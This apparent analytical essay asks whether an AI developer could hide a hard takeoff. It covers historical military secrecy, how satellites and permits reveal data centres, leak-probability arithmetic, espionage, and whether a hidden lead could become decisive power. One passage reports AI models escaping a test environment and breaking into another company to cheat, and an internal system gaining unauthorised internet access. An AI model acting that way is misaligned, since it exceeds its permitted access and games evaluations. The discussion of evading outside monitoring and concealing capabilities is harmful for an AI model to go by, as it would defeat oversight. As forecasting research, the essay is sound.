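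The B-2 was too big a project to hide in this way. The Air Force named the company that would build it in October 1981, published its total cost in 1986 and displayed the aircraft on 22 November 1988, eight months before its first flight. The government tried to hide the bomber's design rather than its existence. This secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the programme's cost, and an engineer still sold information about the bomber's radar to the Soviet Union.

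| Aircraft | First flight | Government acknowledged it | Time it flew in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-117 | 1981 | November 1988 | About 7 years |
| B-2 | July 1989 | October 1981 | None |
| Tacit Blue | 1982 | 1996 | About 14 years |

Tacit Blue was an experimental stealth aircraft that made 135 flights before the Air Force put it into storage in 1985. It never entered production, and the public didn't hear about it for another 11 years. Like the F-117, it shows that a government can keep a particular machine secret for far longer than a hard takeoff would last, even when the public knows about the technology behind it.

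The United States could also show what stealth did without revealing how it worked. Green and Long think it misled the Soviet Union about the details in the 1980s while leaving no doubt that stealth was real. In a review of their article, Holmes (2020, *Article Review 145*) argued that governments usually have this option. For example, a navy can prove that it can hit a distant ship and still hide how its missile finds the target.

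The known cases make secrecy look harder than it is because they exclude programmes that are still secret. A historian writing about secret aircraft in 1995 would have left out Tacit Blue, which was still secret, and nobody knows how many other programmes are missing today. Suppose a government starts 20 secret programmes, and the public learns of 12 within ten years but never hears of the other eight. A historian who studied only the 12 would conclude that no secret lasts more than a decade. The Manhattan Project may be especially misleading because it was enormous and ended with the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A small programme that achieved less would have been easier to hide and forget.

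### Leads that didn't exist

Besides missing real advantages, rivals imagine ones that don't exist. The Manhattan Project began partly because scientists who had fled Europe feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Their fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered fission and Germany had excellent physicists. But Germany gave up the attempt in 1942, and American investigators didn't find strong evidence of this until late 1944. Flyorov had guessed correctly that secrecy in the West meant progress towards a bomb, but people in the West who made the same guess about Germany were wrong.

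Soviet leaders later encouraged this kind of mistake. At a 1955 air show, the Soviet air force flew its few new long-range bombers past in a way that made them look far more numerous. American intelligence predicted a fleet of hundreds, and the United States built up its own force to more than 2,500 bombers. The Soviet Union made only 93 of the model that had caused the alarm.

Khrushchev's missile boasts, which Emery-Xu and colleagues also discuss, created fears of a "missile gap" in the same way. A committee advising President Eisenhower warned in 1957 that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and the Air Force and the CIA thought it might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. An American official first made clear publicly in October 1961 that the United States knew it was ahead.

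The United States tried a deception of its own in tests of a missile defence system in the 1980s. It planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Soviet observers would think the interceptor had hit it. The first three interceptors missed by too much for this to work. Before the fourth test, in June 1984, the team made the target easier for the interceptor to find, and officials presented the hit as a success. The Pentagon later dropped the deception, partly because discovery would have damaged its reputation for advanced technology.

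Outsiders therefore have to compare what a rival says with what it does. Mihalka's *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981* does this for Soviet weapons because little direct evidence of Soviet aims was available. But actions can mislead too. Holmes notes that Soviet warships looked fearsome because they carried their missiles and antennae on deck, while better American ships hid their missiles inside the hull.

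An AI company might likewise go quiet because it has made a breakthrough, or because an expensive training run has failed. Suppose 5 percent of companies have a major breakthrough, and 90 percent of those become more secretive. If 30 percent of the other companies also become more secretive, for ordinary reasons, then there is only about a 14 percent chance that a company that goes quiet is hiding a breakthrough. Silence is some evidence of a breakthrough, but a government that treated it as proof would usually be wrong.

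Observers can miss even progress that a company isn't trying to hide. DeepSeek shocked American policymakers because they had assumed China couldn't produce competitive AI at scale (Hoover Institution, 2026). Yet the company had published earlier models and explained many of its methods.

### What carries over to AI

The Manhattan Project depended on powers that no AI company has. Taxpayers financed it without knowing, the government asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and soldiers guarded the towns where many of its workers lived. An AI company has to persuade investors to fund it, and its employees live in ordinary cities and can take jobs with competitors. A company that told the White House about a takeoff might get help keeping it secret, but probably less than the Manhattan Project had in wartime.

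Civilian engineers can learn to keep military secrets. Ernest Herold, a former NATO official and IBM executive who joined Long on the International Security podcast, said that technology companies are open by habit but adapt quickly when a government customer needs secrecy. He also said some companies had refused military work because they objected to its purpose. Some AI researchers might accept secrecy to keep a model away from China but still object to hiding a takeoff from Congress.

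A rival could use a stolen AI model much sooner than the Soviet Union could use stolen bomb designs. After Fuchs described the plutonium bomb, the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build a reactor and produce plutonium, and it didn't test a bomb until four years later. Someone who copied an AI model's weights could run the model within days, given enough suitable chips, so the developer could lose most of its lead in one theft.

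The same ease of copying would make a lead more useful while it lasted. In the first year after Hiroshima, the United States had only a handful of bombs because it could produce plutonium and enriched uranium only slowly. It needed years to build a large enough stockpile, and this was one of the main limits on its monopoly. An AI developer would not face that delay, because it could run thousands of copies of a new model on the chips it already owned.

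Secrecy can also keep an army from practising with a new weapon. France developed an early machine gun, the *mitrailleuse*, in such secrecy in the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made almost no difference in the war with Prussia that followed. This would be less of a problem for a developer with an AI that did research, because staff could use the AI every day. The developer would be less sure how well the AI could perform tasks it could only try on outsiders, such as defeating a foreign government's computer security.

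The most important difference may be that an AI developer could benefit from its advantage without threatening anyone. The states Green and Long describe usually hope never to fight the war they are preparing for, so a hidden weapon that stays unused brings them little. A developer in a hard takeoff would use its AI immediately to build a better one. In the formula above, the chance of using the capability would rise from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, and each loss in the table would become about ten times larger. Even for the capability in the top left, which a state should readily reveal, the loss from revealing it would then be 4, against a political gain of 3. The developer would have little reason to show its AI unless it wanted to intimidate rivals or bargain with them, and it could wait to do either until they were too far behind to respond.

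## Could a developer keep a takeoff secret?

A developer that planned to wait until its rivals were too far behind to catch up would have to keep the takeoff secret. Satellites photograph its data centres, suppliers know what it buys, and its staff, investors and customers each see part of its work. Foreign spies may see more than any of them. Some of these observers would probably notice something odd during a takeoff, but few could prove what it was.

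### Buildings and power

The largest data centres are nearly impossible to hide. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that the biggest site it tracks, Anthropic and Amazon's at New Carlisle, could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing equipment in November 2026. It puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

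Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how outsiders measure data centres. Researchers find a site through news reports or by spotting cleared land on satellite images. They recognise a data centre by its cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. The generators need air quality permits, which local governments often put online and which can show how much power the owner expects to use. The researchers also count the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the building can remove. At a Google building in Omaha, they saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

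They can then estimate the number of chips:

chips = power for computing ÷ (power per chip × allowance for other equipment).

A 1,000-megawatt site would hold about 480,000 chips drawing 1.2 kilowatts each if the site's total power were 1.74 times what the chips draw, the ratio Epoch uses for some servers. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

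Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, which makes them harder to assess. A developer could therefore own more hardware than outsiders have counted, though it probably couldn't hide a site as large as the New Carlisle data center campus.

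A developer wouldn't need to build anything during a hard takeoff, which would run mostly on chips already in place. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, companies now take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. That is very fast for construction but much slower than a takeoff that lasts a few months at most. Observers would have seen the data centers go up long before, and they might see nothing new once the takeoff began.

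### What are the chips doing?

Hiding hardware is much harder than hiding its use. A rival trying to enforce MAIM would struggle to tell AI research from serving customers inside a data centre, and outsiders with only satellite images may not know which company is using it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates the site's cost at $9 billion and its power at 237 megawatts, but marks its user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which its competitor SpaceXAI owns. Users are hard to identify partly because people can use many AI supercomputers remotely through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

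The local electricity company knows how much power a site draws, but this might do little to expose a secret takeoff. If the chips are already busy most of the time, moving them from serving customers to research would barely change the site's power use. Running at full power around the clock might not look suspicious either, even if customers use less at night, because chips are so expensive that any sensible owner would try to fill the quiet hours with research anyway.

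A more promising idea is to compare a company's total computing capacity with the amount its customers use. Whatever is left over must be idle or doing internal work. Suppose a company has a million chips and its customers use half of them. If outsiders estimate the total to within a factor of 1.4, their figure could be between about 710,000 and 1.4 million. If they estimate customer use to within a factor of two, that figure could be between 250,000 and a million. Their estimate of what is left over could then be between zero and 1.15 million chips, when the true figure is 500,000.

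Better estimates of internal use would require knowing how many requests customers make, how long the answers are, which model produces each one and how many chips that model needs. Companies rarely publish all of this. Epoch AI notes that even developers' arrangements for renting computing capacity are often secret. An exact figure still wouldn't be enough to distinguish an intelligence explosion from an ordinary, expensive training run.

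In a September 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo similarly thought it would be relatively easy to find out where chips are and whether they are switched on, but that telling what they are computing would take more research. He was discussing equipment that countries might install to enforce an agreement, and these things are harder to determine from satellite images.

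### Purchases, money and customers

Chip suppliers would notice a sudden large order, but the chips would arrive too late to matter much. Epoch AI's estimates assume that a chip goes into use about three months after it is sold, and most hard takeoffs would be over or nearly over by then. Huge orders are also normal now, so one that would have stood out in 2020 would look like another company trying to keep up with its competitors. Epoch found that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent.

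A developer's spending would do little to reveal a takeoff either, because most of it would come before the takeoff started. In Epoch's model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. Lenders and shareholders can easily see spending on that scale, but a developer with enough cash for the next few months wouldn't have to explain itself to new investors during the takeoff.

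Public shareholders might make secrecy harder. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* mentions that Anthropic's shares traded on the stock market by November 2026. Many more people therefore have reason to study its accounts. The accounts would show a large bill for computing but not what the computers had done, and an eight-week takeoff could fit between two quarterly reports.

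A company whose AI did its research might stop advertising for researchers. Recruiters and rivals would see the vacancies disappear, but companies also stop hiring when they run short of money or reorganise. Over a few weeks, the change might be too small to notice.

Customers might notice slower service or tighter usage limits if the developer moved chips to internal work, but they would see the same changes if the product became more popular. The developer could avoid these signs by taking chips from other internal projects and continuing to sell its existing model. A product or discovery far beyond that model's abilities would be much stronger evidence of a takeoff, but the developer would decide whether to release it.

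### How many people would know?

An employee could tell outsiders what no satellite can show them. The chance that one does depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each person who understands what is happening has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any month, and that everyone decides independently. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^(people × months).

At this invented rate, the chance of a leak within six months is about 45 percent if 1,000 people know the secret and under 2 percent if only 30 do. The 5 percent weekly risk used in earlier examples would mean that about 2,200 people know.

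A developer might cut the number of people working on a project from 1,000 to 30 by having AI do the work. In an ordinary research project, engineers write code, run experiments and repair what breaks, and each learns something about the results. If AI systems did all this, a small team might be enough to set goals, check the most important findings and keep the machines running. AI workers don't change employers or talk to journalists, and each copy needs only the information for its own task. The company could therefore run an enormous project that few people understood.

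A developer couldn't assemble a secret team overnight. In the first week of a takeoff, it would still employ its other researchers, who might notice that a few colleagues had stopped discussing their work, or that the AI they used had become much better. The developer could withhold its best AI from them, but their work would then suffer. Anyone it moved out of the project would already know something about it, and might resent the move.

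AI workers could also expose the project by accident. IBTimes UK reports that during a test in July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat. In September, an internal OpenAI system exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). A company hiding a takeoff could not control how the victim of such a break-in responded.

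Companies can also restrict information without replacing anybody. In 2025 OpenAI tightened staff vetting and its controls on sensitive information, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced* describes a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can discuss a project only with colleagues cleared for it. OpenAI used it for the o1 model, then codenamed Strawberry.

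These controls haven't stopped people from talking. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Nobody has published how many people knew enough to do so, but if there were 2,000 and 24 of them talked within six months, the leak rate would be 1 in 500 per person-month, 20 times the rate above. At that rate, even a secret shared by only 30 people would have about a 30 percent chance of leaking within six months.

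Thirty carefully chosen people might be more discreet than that. The Axios sources were describing worries that their companies had already partly acknowledged, which is easier than exposing a project whose existence is secret. But people in the middle of a takeoff might be more frightened, and one person's decision to speak could encourage others. The parts of this calculation I trust least are the rate and the assumption that people decide independently whether to speak.

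### How long do large secrets last?

The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate leak rates from real cases. He wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings, by asking how long so many people could have kept quiet. He took his rates from three secrets that insiders exposed:

- PRISM, the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes assumed that up to 30,000 people knew.
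- The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes allowed 6,700 people and 25 years, counting from the time when penicillin could have cured them.
- Misleading forensic work at the FBI, for which he allowed 500 people and six years.

Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and used that to calculate the minimum chance per year that any one person involved would expose it. His estimates ranged from about 1 in 245,000 for PRISM to 1 in 4,100 for the FBI case.

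The table applies the previous example's arithmetic to these rates. The middle column assumes 200 people, the number of employees who know the full abilities of OpenBrain's hidden model in *AI 2027*.

| Chance that one person leaks | 30 people, six months | 200 people, six months | 1,000 people, six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 245,000 a year (Grimes's lowest) | Under 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 4,100 a year (Grimes's highest) | 0.4% | 2% | 12% |
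| 1 in 10,000 a month (invented) | 2% | 11% | 45% |
| 1 in 500 a month (if 24 of 2,000 talk) | 30% | 91% | Nearly 100% |

Grimes concluded that large conspiracies soon fail, but he was considering secrets that have to last for years or decades. At his lowest leak rate, a group of about 2,500 reaches a 5 percent chance of exposure in five years. At the same rate, a group of roughly 25,000 could keep a secret for six months with the same chance of exposure. His paper is therefore better evidence that a developer could hide a short takeoff than that it couldn't.

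Grimes's rates are also very uncertain. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Kurtis Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes used the size of whole institutions because nobody knows how many people knew each secret. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency had known about PRISM, the rate for that case would be 100 times higher. Grimes chose large numbers to be generous to the conspirators. That makes sense for his argument about moon landings, but it makes his rates too low for a realistic forecast.

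Hagen's other main objection, which points in the opposite direction, is that Grimes's rates may be too high because he could study only secrets that came out. Historians of secret aircraft have the same problem. Hagen also points out that the three cases have little in common. For example, the Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals, whereas Snowden had to plan meticulously and take enormous personal risks.

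The formula also had a mathematical mistake. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that when the number of conspirators changed over time, the formula could make a secret less likely to have come out as the years passed. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* and noted that his conclusions, which assumed a constant number, still stood. The corrected formula still never allows more than one expected leak a year, so even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would have about a 61 percent chance of lasting six months. The table leaves out that limit.

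I wouldn't use any row of the table as a forecast. The estimates for 1,000 people range from almost no risk to near certainty, and we don't have the evidence to tell which is right. But at every rate, the risk falls when fewer people know, which is why it matters so much that AI workers could replace people who would otherwise have to know.

### Would anyone believe a leak?

The table counts a leak as soon as somebody talks, but a leak exposes a takeoff only if other people believe it. People constantly claim AI breakthroughs, so an employee who posted that the intelligence explosion had begun might be dismissed as another enthusiast.

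Suppose one in a hundred claims that a developer is hiding a takeoff is true. If true claims are ten times as likely as false ones to come from a confirmed employee, then confirming that the person making the claim works at the company raises the probability from 1 percent to about 9 percent. If she instead supplies detailed logs of AI systems doing research, and true claims are 200 times as likely to come with such logs, the probability rises to about 67 percent. A large collection of internal messages or separate confirmation from several colleagues might raise it as much. Employees who hand over such material may be fired or sued, and whistleblower law affects how many will risk it.

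Documents will become less convincing as AI gets better at forging them. A result that outsiders can check avoids this problem. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, with the help of a research version of Anthropic's Claude. The communities behind the proof-checking system Lean and its mathematical library said they had formally verified it. Outsiders can accept such a proof without trusting Anthropic. But it would show only that people and AI together had solved a very hard problem, and would be weak evidence of whether AI was improving itself, or how fast.

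Grimes's cases show that insiders can be right for years without much effect. Between 1992 and 1997, the FBI scientist Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about unreliable forensic methods, and they ignored him. Researchers published results from the Tuskegee study while it was still running. Hagen argues that many leaks fail because people dismiss them as rumours or hear about them too late to act.

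The Axios report had a better reception. Representative Greg Casar called for the public to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, according to IBTimes UK. It helped that the report came from an established outlet with many sources, and that both companies responded by describing their safety measures. But the delay Schatz criticized could last longer than an entire hard takeoff.

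A developer doesn't have to keep its secret as long if outsiders are slow to believe a leak. In the earlier example of a twelve-week takeoff, the secret had to last seven weeks because others needed five to respond. If outsiders spent another three weeks deciding whether the leak was genuine, the secret would have to last only four. At a 5 percent weekly risk of a leak, the chance of keeping it long enough would rise from about 70 to 81 percent.

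### Spies

A foreign intelligence service can steal documents that an employee would be afraid to copy, and it doesn't have to convince the public of anything. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, claim that Chinese spies have "almost certainly" infiltrated every leading American AI developer. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including people at top AI companies. In their earlier investigation, insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his company was "the leading Chinese AI lab".

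The public evidence is weaker than "almost certainly" suggests. Harris and Harris cite a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key that unlocked customers' data. These cases show China has the motive and some ability. The claim about every company rests mostly on anonymous interviews. Harris and Harris want the government to help secure AI research, which may make alarming accounts easier for them to believe.

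Kokotajlo somewhat supports the claim. He told Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies say their companies have probably been penetrated already, and that China could take something if it really wanted to. His sources may overlap with those of Harris and Harris, and it is a security team's job to assume the worst. Some of what Harris and Harris heard also predates OpenAI's clampdown in 2025. I think China likely has some access to some of these companies, but I'm much less certain that it could see inside a small, closely guarded project.

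With an AI workforce, a developer would have fewer employees for spies to recruit, and each would be harder to reach. But AI workers exchange instructions and results as text, and the developer would probably want to keep records to check their work. A hacker who got into the right server could read what a whole research department had been doing, without finding an employee who understood it. A developer might therefore get better at keeping secrets from journalists but no better at keeping them from a foreign government.

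### Who would find out first?

A takeoff would be easiest to hide from the public, which depends on others to find and publish the evidence. If 30 people knew about an eight-week takeoff, the chance of a leak would be about 0.6 percent at an invented rate of 1 in 10,000 per person per month, and about 11 percent at 1 in 500. Even after a leak, people would have to decide whom to believe.

Rival companies would be harder to fool. They hire one another's staff and hear the same gossip, which Harris and Harris found a "surprisingly reliable" guide to what would happen next in AI. They can also buy detailed tracking of data centres from firms such as SemiAnalysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis's model isn't public. A rival owns the Colossus 1 building. The owner may not know what Anthropic's chips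 are computing there, but it is better placed than an analyst with satellite images to notice a change in their power use. A company close to its own breakthrough could also make sense of a rumour that the general public wouldn't understand.

Foreign intelligence services are probably the hardest of the three to keep out, as the Soviet penetration of the Manhattan Project suggests. Harris and Harris argue that China may at times know more about OpenAI's most advanced work than the US government does, since American agencies can't lawfully spy on American companies. Speed would still give a developer some protection, because within a few weeks a spy would have to recognise what he had found and report it, and his government would have to believe him.

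If Harris and Harris are right, even an American developer that kept its secret well at home couldn't count on keeping the chance of detection by a hostile state below 40 percent, the limit in the earlier example of preventive strikes. But a developer that expected a decisive advantage might accept a much higher risk.

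## Could a hidden lead become a decisive advantage?

A developer that hides a takeoff gains time before anyone responds. What it can do with that time depends on how fast its AI improves and how much it can achieve without building anything outsiders would notice.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival when AI begins to speed up its research. In those four months, the developer would make eight months of ordinary progress if its research went twice as fast as normal, and forty months if it went ten times as fast.

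The rival may then speed up in the same way. It will still be four months behind, but each of those months now brings as much progress as ten did before, so the gap between the two companies' AI stays at forty months of ordinary progress. But the leader has any particular capability to itself for only four months. If progress later stalls, perhaps because neither company can get enough chips, the rival catches up four months after the leader stops.

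*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 the best AI systems could complete only those AI research tasks that take a person seconds. By September 2026 they could do some that take experts hours or days. A developer with a forty-month lead in September 2026 would have had that month's best models while its rival still had those of May 2023. If the lead had been eight months, the rival would have had the best models of January 2026, and it is much less obvious that the leader could have dominated it.

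### How long are current leads?

A four-month lead is realistic. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 Epoch AI estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by four months. A competitor with good closed models of its own may be less than four months behind.

Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". There is no sign of this yet in the four-month lag, but the prediction was about later cycles and could still come true.

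All such figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they can't reveal a hidden lead. Suppose company A releases a model in March and company B matches it in July. A seems to be four months ahead. But if A finished its model one month before releasing it and B finished five months before, both reached that level in February and A had no lead. If instead A waited five months and B waited one, A's real lead was eight months. An outsider who sees only the release dates can't tell these cases apart.

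### Has progress already sped up?

In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research. It thought the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's conclusion, and that the argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration. Anthropic later let METR investigate for itself, and for 11 weeks from August to October, METR's researchers interviewed staff and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models.

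According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, the figure was 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

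METR's range implies that a four-month lead equals between five and twelve months of ordinary progress. The real figure could be lower, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also rise as AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. A developer could therefore have very productive staff and still be far from a tenfold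 acceleration.

METR's investigation also showed how much outsiders can miss. The blogger thezvi explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration was clear only when the unreleased models were included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

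So a developer's progress can double in speed while well-informed outsiders doubt that much has changed. Anthropic invited the investigators in and the public learned the result, so the speed-up wasn't successfully concealed. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing what drove the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If McCandlish is right, keeping those methods secret helps to preserve Anthropic's lead.

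### Will the acceleration feed on itself?

Doubling the pace once is very different from a process that keeps getting faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when AI progress would go on accelerating even if a developer's staff and computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens if

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research) × (effect of better algorithms on AI) > 1.

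Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms has roughly tripled each year and they assume that research effort has too. They put the effect of better algorithms on AI at about 6.5, measured on Epoch's index. Each extra point on the index therefore has to make research more than about 15 percent (1/6.5) more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent.

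At 9 percent, the product is about 0.6, so the feedback amplifies progress, but each round adds less than the last. If a company hired enough people to make its algorithms 10 percent more efficient, the better AI would eventually add about another 6 percent, then 3 percent, and so on, for a total of about 24 percent. At 15 percent, the additions would stop shrinking.

Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They also stress how uncertain the inputs are. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that research effort may be growing faster than they assumed. If that effort has been quadrupling each year, the threshold would be about 19 percent. Their paper appeared before METR's November findings, but the two aren't independent,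 because Cunningham works at METR and contributed to both.

Chan and colleagues also conclude that AI's contribution hasn't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion but is probably approaching it. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They consider what would happen once AI did all the research. More AI labour would produce better AI, but each further advance would be harder to find. Historical data from three areas of AI research suggest that the first effect would outweigh the second. If nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 18 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

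A four-month lead would give a developer little advantage at the start of such an explosion. If the pace of progress rose by the same percentage every month until it reached ten times normal, the leader would make about five months of ordinary progress in the first four months and about 31 in the last four. A developer on this path would have to stay ahead for more than a year before its lead became enormous, which is too slow to count as a hard takeoff.

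Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite Anthropic's report that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. If Claude never had to wait, a session could finish up to five times faster. As a company automates more of the work, the remaining human part takes up a larger share of the total time, so the last steps towards full automation could bring the largest gains in speed. Pistillo and colleagues say companies expect to reach full automation in 2027 or 2028.

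Training the AI's successor could still take three months or more. A developer with a four-month lead would have time for one such run, and would have to fit forty months of progress around it. The developer might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model it had already trained, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how much progress that could produce.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why this delay matters so much. He borrows an idea from the study of epidemics, the reproduction number, which is the average number of people each patient infects. For AI research he defines it as

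R = χa/σ,

where a is how much better AI raises research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later models. However much research the developer does, an improvement can't grow by more than a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes three months, a tenfold gain takes ten months. To get there in four, the developer would have to shorten the cycle to about five weeks.

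Burtsev also finds that progress can be fast while R is below 1, and that R can pass 1 before anybody notices an acceleration. A developer might therefore be in an intelligence explosion without knowing it, and couldn't decide to hide the explosion until it noticed.

His model also implies that secrecy could stop the explosion a company was trying to hide. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they reach 1.1, and progress feeds on itself. If one laboratory stops sharing but keeps learning from the other, improvements no longer circulate between them, and the combined R falls to 0.7, too low to sustain the explosion. Only a developer whose own work gave it an R above 1 could continue a takeoff in secret.

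### Would months be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if an intelligence explosion was fast (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He thinks AI might go from roughly matching people to being substantially superhuman in months. The leader could then use its AI for hacking, drone swarms and much better missile defence. Robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. He thinks this advantage would be decisive even against a country with nuclear weapons.

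Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that slightly better AI would let its owner dominate a rival with slightly worse AI. Very advanced AI might well defeat today's, but there may be no level of capability at which AI could defeat AI just one level below it. On the scale they imagine, a developer might need to reach level 30 while its competitors were still at level 15 to dominate them.

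Much of this disagreement is about speed. If ordinary progress adds one level every two months (an invented rate), a four-month lead amounts to four levels at twice the normal pace and 20 levels at ten times that pace. Someone who expects a tenfold acceleration could accept Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's requirement of 15 levels and still agree with Aschenbrenner that a few months would be enough.

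They have two further objections that are harder to answer by assuming a high speed. The first is theft, because companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only level five can withstand a determined effort by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think a company could reach level five in a few months, so a single theft in the middle of a hard takeoff could still wipe out a forty-month lead.

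Secrecy does protect the leader from another way of catching up, called distillation, in which competitors train their own models on the answers a better model gives its customers. A hidden model has no customers, so competitors can't distill it. But the developer would get the same protection by announcing the model without releasing it.

The other objection is that military power depends on manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the view that armies mainly need large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and that robotics is advancing too slowly for AI to mass-produce them quickly. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who similarly argues that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. Fearon also thinks that nuclear states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that a superintelligence would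 struggle to overcome.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), illustrates what Aschenbrenner's side has in mind. If the technological history of the past century had happened ten times as fast, about 200 days would have passed between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first atomic bomb test. But the bomb required enormous factories as well as physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science much more than fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

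### Hidden and visible routes to power

The time that a project takes is roughly

(research time ÷ speed-up) + time for everything else.

The table applies this to three invented projects. All the figures are in months.

| Project | Research at normal pace | Building, testing and waiting | Total with research twice as fast | Total with research ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a rival's computer networks | 18 | 2 | 11 | 3.8 |
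| Winning over a few key officials | 6 | 6 | 9 | 6.6 |
| Building a missile defence system | 30 | 60 | 75 | 63 |

A developer with a four-month lead could finish only the break-in before its rival reached the same level of AI, and only at the higher speed. The missile defence system would take at least 60 months however much AI sped up research, unless AI also sped up construction.

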